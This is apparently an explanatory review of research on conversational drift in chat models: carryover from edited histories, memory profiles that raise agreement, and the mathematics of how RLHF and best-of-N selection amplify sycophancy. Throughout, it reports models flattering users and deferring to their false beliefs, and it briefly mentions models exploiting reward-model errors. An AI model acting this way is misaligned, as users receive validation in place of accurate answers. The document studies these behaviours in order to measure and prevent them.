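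One edit added a truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value. Recovery was 66%, compared with 51% after an equally long note with no useful content. Another edit rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value originally. Recovery was 44%, compared with 50% when the team left the history alone. Both edits showed the correct value, so a model that only copied what it saw should have benefited from both. A plausible reason for the loss is that the rewritten history marked the entry as finished, so the new model had no reason to return to it. But more of the loss was in other entries, and the team has no explanation for that.

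A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with a database behind them. The team varied whether the agent's last change had reached the database and whether the history reported success or failure. When the change had not reached the database, a false report of success lowered the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28%. When it had, a true report of success raised the share from 38% to 49%. In tasks where the change had added a database record, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same record again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

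Honesty may not be the only reason the note worked in the first experiment. The note came in a user's message, whereas the rewritten entry appeared as the agent's own action, and models may treat the two differently. Much of the benefit came from supplying the correct answer. In a follow-up, a note containing only the correct value improved results by about 12 points over the unedited history, compared with 16 for the full note. A note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

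This suggests that telling a chatbot "say she joined in March" will work better than telling it "that's wrong". It also means that the advice to delete bad replies does not always apply. Deletion works well when the bad text is the whole problem, as with an unwanted paragraph, but an agent that has changed a file or booked a table needs an accurate account of what it did.

### A proposed feedback loop

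*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) combines selection and carryover into a theory of how long conversations go wrong. According to Yao, a chat system infers what the user wants beyond the literal message and picks a way of responding. The reply stays in the context and shapes the next inference. Users who dislike the replies correct them or leave, while those who stay tend to approve, so replies of the approved kind accumulate. Over time, the system responds more to this history and less to the latest message.

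Yao illustrates this with an exhausted user who repeatedly refuses to finish a report for work. The chatbot keeps proposing easier ways to write it, and finally treats her continued replies as evidence that she wants to go on. Yao acknowledges that no controlled experiment has tested the theory.

Experiments on edited histories show that earlier replies affect later ones, sometimes even when the model has been told that the earlier replies are wrong. It is also plausible that users keep the replies that agree with them, since people rate advice more highly when it takes their side. No experiment has yet tested both steps together by having real users keep and discard replies over a long conversation and measuring whether the model's new replies move towards their preferences. In the studies of carryover and self-conditioning, researchers either wrote the earlier answers or took whatever the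 model produced.

Yao also claims that the system picks each reply to keep the user talking. Training on approval or continued use could favour such replies, but a model's weights don't change during a chat, and these experiments did not test Yao's claim.

The evidence suggests that drift can reverse while a conversation continues, although Yao claims it can only slow. In tests by Simhi and colleagues, a sycophantic reply to a mistaken user was followed by a non-sycophantic one 75% of the time, and changing the subject removed most carryover. Pakhomov and colleagues improved recovery by adding a single note, even though the original error stayed in the conversation.

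Yao predicts that corrections made late in a conversation stop working and even strengthen the behaviour they target. Corrections sometimes fail. When Cheng, Zhu and colleagues labelled a draft wrong, models still followed its structure, and Gumaan found that an instruction not to repeat a command made the command slightly more likely. But both failures occurred at the first correction, without a long history of approval, and corrections that supplied the right answer worked. It remains a conjecture that corrections would lose their effect after weeks of friendly conversation.

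### When the text leaves the context

These effects of earlier text end when that text leaves the context. Starting a new conversation removes all of it, and editing an earlier message usually removes the replies after it. In very long conversations, some products automatically drop or summarise old turns. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only its most recent turns reduced self-conditioning, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

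In ordinary chats, a model's answers often depend less on its earlier replies than one might expect. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer users' later messages from real conversations with different amounts of history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as those written with the full history, or better, according to an AI judge. The answers were also about 25% shorter, because models with the full text tended to repeat what they had already written. About 36% of later messages needed no history at all. Removing all history still made answers clearly worse overall, since many of the other messages referred to something earlier in the conversation.

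In one of these conversations, a user received code for one data analysis method and then asked for a different one. The model wrote correct code when its old reply was left out of the context, but when the reply was kept, it carried over a setting that did not suit the new method and introduced a bug.

A summary can still preserve the gist of a reply, including an endorsement, and a user can paste old text into a new chat. The product may also have stored a note about the conversation in the user's memory profile. If none of these applies, the woman who regenerated until the model took her side against her sister has the same one-in-five chance of getting that answer when she asks again in a new conversation.

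## How memory of a user changes later answers

A memory profile can change how likely a model is to give a particular answer without changing the model itself. Suppose the product has noted that a user finds her sister selfish. When she starts a new conversation about another argument with her sister, the product adds that note to the model's input ahead of her question, which may make the answer more likely to favour her side.

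### How products write and use memory

In a common design, a language model reads the user's conversations and writes short statements about her, such as "is vegetarian" or "prefers brief answers", which the product adds to its hidden instructions. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the result as

p = [M ‖ q],

where M is the list of notes, q is the new question, ‖ means that one follows the other, and p is the text the model receives. Two users with the same question can get different answers because M differs. Companies publish little about the details, so part of the evidence for this design comes from people who got chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions.

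Users seldom decide what goes into memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people. Only 4% followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". Their keyword search may have missed some requests, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.6% of 7,051 updates. About half of Dash and colleagues' entries held psychological information, for example that a user feared failure when making career decisions.

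This kind of memory mostly captures what users say. If a user types "less gushing, please", the product can store a preference for plain prose. It has much less to store when a user regenerates the answer without comment, because the user gave no reason for rejecting it.

### Advice with and without a profile

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of memory using real users' conversation histories. They gave 38 students at US colleges a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini and asked them to use it for two weeks in place of their usual AI tools. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries, about coursework, personal finance, food and other topics.

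The team then took ten conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and shortened them into questions any student might ask. In one, a guest brings non-vegan dishes to a vegan friend's dinner. In another, a traveller goes to a hotel while a friend without a visa spends a 17-hour layover in the airport. Each question ended with a version of "Was I wrong?" Five models answered in four conditions:

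- with nothing before the question;
- after synthetic conversations, which were unrelated exchanges generated by ChatGPT and joined together to match the length of a student's history;
- after the student's own conversation history;
- with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences distilled from that history.

GPT-4o labelled an answer sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, its labels matched the majority label from three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

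| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with synthetic conversations | Change with student's history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1* | +2* | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6* |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5* | +3* |

An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant. Jain and colleagues give the changes as percentages, but they are percentage points. So Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user in 30% of answers without a memory profile and in roughly 75% with one. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, although a second analysis in the appendix, which estimates all the conditions together, gives a rise of about six points with a profile. Newer models have since replaced all five.

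In three of the models, a 20-sentence profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. One likely reason is that the prompt with the profile included an instruction to use the user's personality traits in the answer, while the prompt with the history did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have mattered more than the information. They did not test the instruction with an empty profile or another person's profile, so the two effects can't be separated. In the two models they checked, agreement was not significantly related to how accurately the model had captured the student's personality.

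The synthetic conversations raise a similar doubt about whether the histories make a model more agreeable by teaching it what the user likes. Unrelated text, which contained nothing about the student, made GPT 4.1 Mini about as agreeable as the student's own history did. The cause may be the length of the context or the examples set by the earlier replies in it. But unrelated text made GPT 5.1 less agreeable, and its answers were sycophantic over ten points more often after a real history than after equally long unrelated text. Llama 4 Scout's figures are less reliable because it produced gibberish after many of the long contexts, and the team had to exclude those cases.

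In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared the effects of a user's own profile with those of a different user's profile. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to a particular invented user and designed to make the model agree with that user. They counted agreement only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Placing the user's own profile just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points.

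So the profile's content mattered in that experiment. But the team wrote each message with its user in mind, so the profiles were probably more relevant than most stored notes are to most questions. The effect also shrank to about four points when roughly 24,000 words of unrelated conversation separated the profile from the message.

OpenAI has also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse in ChatGPT. Jain and colleagues and the Meta team both compared answers with and without a finished profile, but neither tracked how answers changed as a profile grew. Jain and colleagues expect mirroring to get stronger with longer use, which has yet to be tested.

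### Political explanations

Jain and colleagues separately tested whether a user's history changes how models present politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each proposed a government policy on topics such as immigration, abortion and taxes, once with the student's conversation history and once without it. The students rated how closely each proposal matched their own views on a four-point scale. This test did not include memory profiles.

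The history alone made no significant difference. The students then read each model's guess at their politics and rated it from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. For each additional point of accuracy, the proposals written with the history came 0.20 points closer to the student's views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini.

This differs from the result for advice. The difference makes sense because a model needs information about someone's politics to tailor a policy to them, but it can tell anyone that they did nothing wrong.

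Part of the political result could instead arise because some students' views are both easy to guess and close to what the model would propose anyway. The analysis does not fully adjust for this. However, the changes in individual students' ratings, which compare each proposal with its counterpart, show the same tendency.

### Writing down a preference from edits

Edits can reveal preferences that the user never states. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which a model infers a preference from a user's past edits and describes it in words. Their algorithm for doing this, CIPHER, needs the document the user is working from, the model's draft and the user's edited version. For each new document, it takes these steps:

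1. It finds the most similar earlier documents, up to five, and retrieves the preference it recorded for each.
2. It asks the model to merge these into one description, such as "concise, with bullet points".
3. It adds the description to the prompt, and the model writes a draft.
4. It measures the edit distance between the draft and the user's version, which is the smallest number of pieces of text that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other.
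5. If the distance is small, it stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, it asks the model what preference would explain the edits and stores the answer.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 wrote the drafts and played the user, whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. This simulated user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance for summaries from 48,269 to 32,974, or nearly a third. For emails, its best version cut the total by 73%. On summaries, CIPHER still fell far short of a model given the true preferences from the start, which had a total of only 6,573.

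Two simpler methods learned one preference and applied it to every document. Their summaries needed more editing than those of a model that learned nothing, with totals of 57,915 and 65,218 for the two methods. A memory profile can go wrong in the same way if it turns a request about one piece of work into a rule for everything.

CIPHER produces useful drift toward the user's preferences, and the user can read and correct the stored descriptions. But the evidence from people is limited. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's to those of the best rival method in 73% of pairs, and the three people who edited its drafts were following preferences the team had assigned to them. CIPHER also treats an unedited draft as satisfactory, so it would wrongly count the original draft as satisfactory to the user who toned down her paragraph in her email program.

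### Adding a preference to the model's internal state

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the written description of a user with a change to the model's internal state. This state consists of long lists of numbers, one from each layer, that represent the text being processed. Adding another list of numbers to it can push the output in a particular direction, for example towards more formal answers. *UPSHIFT* calculates the list to add for each user from conversations in which she asked for changes, such as "show the derivation" or "make it shorter".

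For each past conversation s, the method records the model's average internal state during its first reply, h(s, first), and during its last reply, after all the user's feedback, h(s, last). It then averages the differences over all S conversations:

v = (1/S) × Σ [h(s, last) − h(s, first)].

The averaging should cancel changes specific to one conversation and leave those the user asks for repeatedly. When she asks something new, the method adds αv to the model's internal state at one layer as it writes, where α sets the strength. The model doesn't need to reread the old conversations, and its weights don't change. Wang and colleagues also tried using only the start of each reply, or only the reply after the first piece of feedback, but the version described here worked best.

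Researchers tested UPSHIFT, a method for steering a model's answers, on 40 simulated users, each an AI model playing a person from a public LinkedIn profile. Each simulated user had 60 conversations with the model being steered. Another AI model, given the same profile, then compared steered and ordinary answers on ten new topics without knowing which were which. The researchers converted this model's choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The steered version of Qwen3-8B scored 1,605 and the ordinary version 1,364, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. The larger Qwen3-32B improved by a similar amount.

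Subtracting the direction instead of adding it gave much worse ratings, so the direction captured something the judge liked. It is less clear that the direction was specific to each user. In a check on five of the users, each user's own direction beat other users' directions by only 32 to 105 points, depending on the model and settings. These ratings may not be directly comparable with the main results, but they suggest that much of the gain came from changes that most of the simulated users wanted.

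UPSHIFT needs access to the model's internal state, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed product such as ChatGPT. It is also harder to inspect than CIPHER, because it stores the preference as a list of numbers. If a user has repeatedly asked for reassurance, those numbers could make later answers more reassuring, and she would have no note to find and delete. Wang and colleagues warn that users may favour sycophancy or unwarranted confidence, and that a system should not always give them what they prefer.

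### Effects on the model's reasoning

Memory can change the reasons a model gives even when its final answer still looks sensible. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 422 questions that require weighing trade-offs but whose answers should not depend on who is asking. They compared the model's written reasoning on each question with and without a short self-description placed before it. Each description covered one of ten attributes, such as age, occupation or disability.

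Another model labelled each step with one of 11 categories of value, such as preventing harm or attending to feelings. The sequences of labels with and without the self-description were then lined up to match as closely as possible, and the score was the number of mismatches divided by the length of the longer sequence. If the labels were "harm, duty, harm" without the self-description and "harm, feelings, feelings" with it, two of the three steps would differ and the score would be 0.67.

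Because a model's reasoning varies from one run to the next, the team also tested additions other than personal attributes. Meaningless ones, such as extra punctuation, had no significant effect on the score. Mentioning a major life event, such as a bereavement, raised it by 78% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% in Qwen3-4B. The ten personal attributes fell in between, and all of them changed the reasoning by more than ordinary variation in all four models tested. Disability and being transgender were usually among the attributes with the largest effects. In one example, the focus of the reasoning moved from protection and ethical responsibility to emotional depth and authentic connection.

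DRIFTLENS found a side effect of memory, not preference-driven drift. Nobody had kept or rejected an answer, and the new reasoning was not necessarily what the user would prefer. The effect may be weaker in real products, because a self-description placed directly before a question seems relevant to it, whereas a profile might contain a dozen notes on different subjects. Extra training reduced the effect in three small models but did not eliminate it. In Qwen3-4B, the best method lowered the average score from 0.242 to 0.204.

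### Personalisation and sycophancy

Memory is meant to change answers to suit the user, so some of the extra agreement could be legitimate. A friend who knows someone well often gives better advice than a stranger. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, an introvert declines to join a friend's wedding party. A profile showing how draining this person finds large events would make the decision easier to defend. The Reddit users had also judged longer posts, which included details that the team removed, so an answer that takes the user's side isn't always a mistake.

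Knowing about the user can even make a model more willing to disagree. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with descriptions of invented users. When the request was for personal advice, the descriptions made answers more emotionally validating but less likely to accept the user's framing, because the models used the person's traits to suggest a different diagnosis of the problem. In debates, however, the descriptions made models more open to the user's position. In a ten-round version that tested only one model, the model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent argued from personal experience.

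The case for calling the results of Jain and colleagues sycophancy is stronger. The facts of each conflict were the same with and without the profile, and a student's questions about coursework or recipes rarely bear on whether it was wrong to bring non-vegan food to a vegan dinner. The extra agreement was also no greater where the model understood the students better, as it should have been if it came from understanding them. A user would have trouble noticing the extra agreement, since she sees only the answer written with her profile.

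Kelley and Riedl suggest separating manner from substance, so that a model may adapt its tone to the user but not its beliefs. This works for a user who wants plainer paragraphs, but it is too strict as a general rule because some facts about a user should change the substance of an answer. An allergy, for example, should change which recipe the model recommends. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead ask whether the user's claim deserves agreement, which allows for such cases but is harder to apply when reasonable people disagree.

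A more practical test is whether the stored note gives a reason for the different answer. An earlier loan that the user's sister still hasn't repaid is a reason to support the user in an argument about a new one. The user's opinion that her sister is selfish is a weak reason, although it is a good clue to which answer she would like.

Models have difficulty making this distinction. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 questions that called for an objective answer, with notes about the user's beliefs included in the context. The median model deferred to those beliefs in at least one of three answers on 98% of the questions. The team had searched for cases that would cause this failure, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

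They also tested ways to fix the problem. When they included only notes close enough in meaning to the question, the failure rate fell from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed to make full use of helpful notes 97% of the time, up from 20%, because the filter had removed most of those too. Having an AI model choose the relevant notes barely reduced sycophancy, probably because a user's opinion on a subject looks relevant to a question about it. A better compromise was to leave the notes in and instruct the model to judge each one's relevance and never treat the user's opinions as facts.

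## How repeated approval changes a model's weights

Unlike a memory profile, training on feedback also affects people who never rate anything. Yet the preference for agreement that training would pick up seems small. In the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, an answer that agreed with the user had at most about a 56% chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal one.

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. They study prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and each answer either agrees with the user or corrects her. They count the model as more sycophantic if it agrees more often after training than before.

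### One round of training

Take a single prompt of this kind, and let y be any answer the model could give. The mathematics needs four quantities:

- **P(y)** is the probability that the reference model gives answer y.
- **Q(y)** is the probability that the trained model gives it.
- **r(y)** is the reward for it.
- **β** is the strength of training.

Training looks for the Q that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × D.

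D is the penalty for departing from the reference model. It is the KL divergence, the average of log(Q(y)/P(y)) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero if training has changed nothing. A larger β gives the penalty less weight. Many papers instead use β for the weight itself, which is the inverse of its meaning here.

One of them, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), derives the best Q in a few lines. Adding a little probability to answer y changes the total at a rate of r(y) − (1/β)(log(Q(y)/P(y)) + 1). At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would raise the total. So log(Q(y)/P(y)) equals βr(y) plus a constant, which gives

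Q(y) = P(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z.

Z is the sum of P(y) × e^(βr(y)) over all answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, every correction earns 0, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by e, or about 2.72, and leaves the weight of corrections alone. A model that used to agree 40% of the time now agrees

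0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6) ≈ 64%

of the time. A model that used to agree 2% of the time moves only to 5.3%. The same feedback therefore has very different effects depending on how sycophantic the model already was.

### When agreement grows

Rewards usually vary within each group of answers, so the general result needs averages. Let A(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects her, and let E stand for an average over the reference model's answers. The reference model agrees at a rate of a = E[A]. The formula for Q makes the trained model's rate E[A × e^(βr)] / Z, where Z is also E[e^(βr)]. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives

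change in agreement = (E[A × e^(βr)] − E[A] × E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together. Because Z is always positive, agreement grows exactly when the reference model's agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(βr) than its other answers.

Write m₁ for the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ for its average among corrections. The change is then

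a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The two models in the example differ because of the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.24 for the model that agreed 40% of the time and about 0.02 for the one that agreed 2% of the time. If a model almost never produces a behaviour, reinforcement learning has few examples of it to reinforce.

If training is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the result simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ β × a(1 − a) × Δ,

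where Δ is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean reward gap. Under weak training, agreement grows if the gap is positive and shrinks if it is negative.

Stronger training can reverse the direction of the shift. In one of the paper's counterexamples, every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, most corrections earn 0, and a few corrections earn much more. If one correction in ten earns 5 and the rest earn 0, corrections average 0.5, so agreement earns more on average. At β = 0.1, an agreement rate of 40% rises to 40.9%. At β = 1, it falls to about 10%, because the few excellent corrections are each weighted by e^5, or about 148, and together outweigh all the other answers.

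### Selecting the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection has a matching result. Let U(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y. For y to be selected, it has to be one of the N draws, and the other N − 1 all have to score lower. If there are no ties, the probability of selecting y is

N × P(y) × U(y)^(N−1).

The same subtraction as before gives

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)).

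Selection depends only on how the answers rank, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their rewards are. If a model agrees with probability a on each draw, and every agreeing answer outranks every correction, the answer selected from N draws agrees with probability 1 − (1 − a)^N. For a model that agrees 40% of the time, the selected answer agrees 64% of the time with two draws and 87% with four. The same formula applied to the user who regenerated until a model took her side against her sister.

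### Several rounds

Companies often train a chat model in several rounds. If the model from one round becomes the reference model for the next, the penalty limits how much the model changes in each round but doesn't keep it near its original behaviour. If the rewards stay the same, k rounds at strength β have the same result as one round at strength kβ. If, in addition, all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, as in the table below, each round multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor.

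| Agreement at the start | Reward gap | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| 2% | 1 | 5.3% | 13% | 29% |
| 40% | 0.24 | 46% | 52% | 58% |

All three rows use β = 1. A gap of 1 is large, since a reward model would learn it from raters who chose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. The last row uses the smaller gap that a reward model would learn from raters who chose the agreeing answer 56% of the time. About four rounds with this smaller gap have the same effect as one round with a gap of 1.

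These figures assume that each round of training reaches its optimum, which real training may not do. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same equivalence between replacing the reference model and weakening the penalty, but in its experiments replacing the reference model gave better results than weakening the penalty to match. The length of training may also matter more than the penalty. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a penalty weight of 0.0001, or β = 10,000. With a penalty that weak, the exact optimum would give almost all the probability to the highest-scoring answers, but they stopped each round after 6,000 steps.

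The figures also assume that the company replaces the reference model in every round. Some developers instead restart from the original model each round and train it with an updated reward model. If the reward gap stayed the same, the model in the first row would reach 64% in every round and never 83%.

The least realistic assumption is that the rewards stay the same, because companies can collect new ratings of the latest model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this with a small chat model, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Over the rounds, the chat model gained less from exploiting errors in its reward model, though some exploitation remained after the fourth. Quality mostly stopped improving after the third. Training that continued from the previous round's model often failed to recover from early exploitation,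 while restarting each round from the original model was more robust.

New ratings can correct a reward model's mistakes about what raters like, but they don't change the raters' preferences. If people keep preferring agreement by the same margin, each new reward model will learn that margin and agreement will keep increasing. To stop that, a company would need to reward the model for correcting users, such as through a separate reward for accuracy that outweighs the margin.

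### How comparisons create the gap

When a reward model learns from pairs of answers, the difference between its scores for agreeing and correcting comes from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects her. Comparing two agreeing answers can show which is clearer, but not whether agreeing was better than correcting.

Let w be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in a particular mixed pair. Under the reward model's formula, that probability corresponds to a reward difference of log(w / (1 − w)), which is 0 if w is 50% and 0.24 if it is 56%. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias, B, as the average of this difference over all mixed pairs, weighting each answer by how often the reference model gives it. If raters' choices fit the formula and the data is unlimited, B equals the mean reward gap Δ.

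It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, but

B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09,

so weak training would make the model agree less. Stronger training would make it agree more. At β = 1, an agreement rate of 40% would rise to 47%, because the model would largely stop giving the grovelling answers and keep the ones that raters liked.

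Real choices may not fit the formula at all. A rater might prefer a blunt correction to flattery, flattery to a gentle correction, and the gentle correction to the blunt one, and no set of scores can reproduce that circle. In this situation, the theory guarantees a positive gap only if B is larger than

ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and the true and predicted probabilities both lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.02, B has to exceed 0.22, which a uniform 56% preference for agreement would just achieve. When B is below the threshold set by ε and δ, the learned gap can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which B is 0.32 but the learned gap is −0.07.

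B measures a preference for whatever the user believes, whichever side of a debate that is. It can be positive both for a user who says a policy works and for one who says it fails, and training would then push the model to agree with each of them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide data on how large the bias is in practice. They had an AI model grade answers from three public datasets of human choices, and flag those that agreed with a user who needed correcting or qualifying. In pairs where only one answer had this fault, their figures imply that raters preferred the faulty answer about:

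- 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, in which Anthropic's crowdworkers played the part of users;
- 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two answers;
- 50% of the time in Community Alignment, which records the choices of paid annotators in five countries.

These are overall rates and not exact values of B, but they suggest reward gaps of about 0.3 or less.

The theory treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, which could add to sycophancy in a way that the mixed pairs don't capture. Raters in all three datasets also tended, reasonably, to prefer the more agreeable answer when the user was right about the facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from such cases that agreement in general earns reward, and then agree with users who are wrong too.

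### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Raters could favour agreement for two reasons. They may think it kinder to support the user, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's false belief and take the agreeing answer to be correct. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater and the user are then the same person. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic reward models and chat models than training on ratings by independent people. Thumbs-up ratings in chat apps are of this kind, since they come from the person who wrote the prompt.

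Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. The closest evidence is the comparison of datasets by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. For each dataset, they took the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer was preferred and subtracted the share in which the less agreeable one was.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | All claims | Moral or interpersonal claims where the user was wrong |
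|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | The users who voted | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Partly the annotators, partly the researchers | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The 23.4-point result for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since its voters were real users with their own opinions at stake. Community Alignment fits less well. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced that dataset, reports that annotators wrote every message after the first in each conversation. Yet the dataset's overall preference for agreement is close to zero. The datasets also differ in their topics, the models that wrote the answers, and the raters' instructions and pay, so the differences in preference for agreement can't be attributed to who wrote the prompt.

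A proper test would have people rate answers to their own prompts, have strangers rate the same answers, and train a model on each set of ratings. The Community Alignment dataset would allow an easier first step, because the same annotators rated answers to both their own prompts and prompts they were given. However, the two sets of prompts would still differ in topic.

There is also a case for using people's ratings of answers to their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that users know far more about the subjects they ask about than hired annotators do. The conjecture seems most plausible for beliefs that users are sure of and can't easily check, such as who was to blame for an argument.

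Independent raters may also have the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that raters who work under the same conditions can develop the same bias, and that checking whether they agree won't reveal it. Agreement wouldn't reveal a common misconception either. If most people believe that muscle turns into fat when they stop exercising, five independent raters could all prefer the answer that says so.

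### Experiments on the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used questions from general-knowledge benchmarks and added pressure from the user, who either suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 that put accuracy first and corrected any mistake. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion weights, then scored all 128 answers.

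The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, corrective answers scored higher on average, and the theory predicts that weak training on those prompts would make a model less sycophantic.

Some of the measured gaps may reflect style, because the instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or more confident prose and the team did not control for tone or length. Some prompts also contained no mistake to correct. In one, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, and in one of the listed templates, the user suggested the right answer.

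The team next tested whether the gap predicts the direction of drift. They divided the prompts by whether the mean gap was positive or negative, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3 not yet trained with reinforcement learning. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap was positive and less so where it was negative.

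This result follows partly from the method, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the gap was measured on answers that one model was instructed to write, and it predicted what would happen to another model's ordinary answers. A company could therefore use it as a practical check before training.

A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts. Only a minority of the prompts had a positive gap, so their number can't explain this. Those prompts may have had larger gaps than the others, the model's answers to them may have been more evenly divided, or its training may have used a different reward.

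None of these experiments involved training a model on new ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did train models, although the feedback came from an AI judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a judge that prioritised it and another with a judge that prioritised its opposite. They never mentioned sycophancy in the instructions, but they told the supportiveness judge to reward answers that validated the user's views.

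After 10 steps of training, the copies trained to prioritise the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the others. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. A control trained with a neutral judge reached 37.9%.

This supports the prediction that more training on the same tilted reward produces more drift. The effect was much smaller than the rise from 40% to 64% in the example, even though the team had selected values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

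### A penalty on agreement

If the reward gap causes the growth in agreement, subtracting the gap from the reward should prevent it. Shapira and colleagues propose replacing r(y) with

r(y) − λA(y)

on prompts where the user is wrong. The size of the penalty, λ, follows from the earlier formulas. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty multiplies them by e^(−βλ). The two cancel if

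λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, agreement would fall anyway, so λ is zero. In the example, λ is 1, so agreeing answers and corrections get the same reward and the model still agrees 40% of the time.

Many other changes to the reward would also stop agreement from growing, but this penalty produces the model closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would have produced. It lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so the model still learns any preference raters have for clear agreeing answers over muddled ones. The penalty is designed only to prevent an increase in agreement, so a model that was sycophantic before training will remain so.

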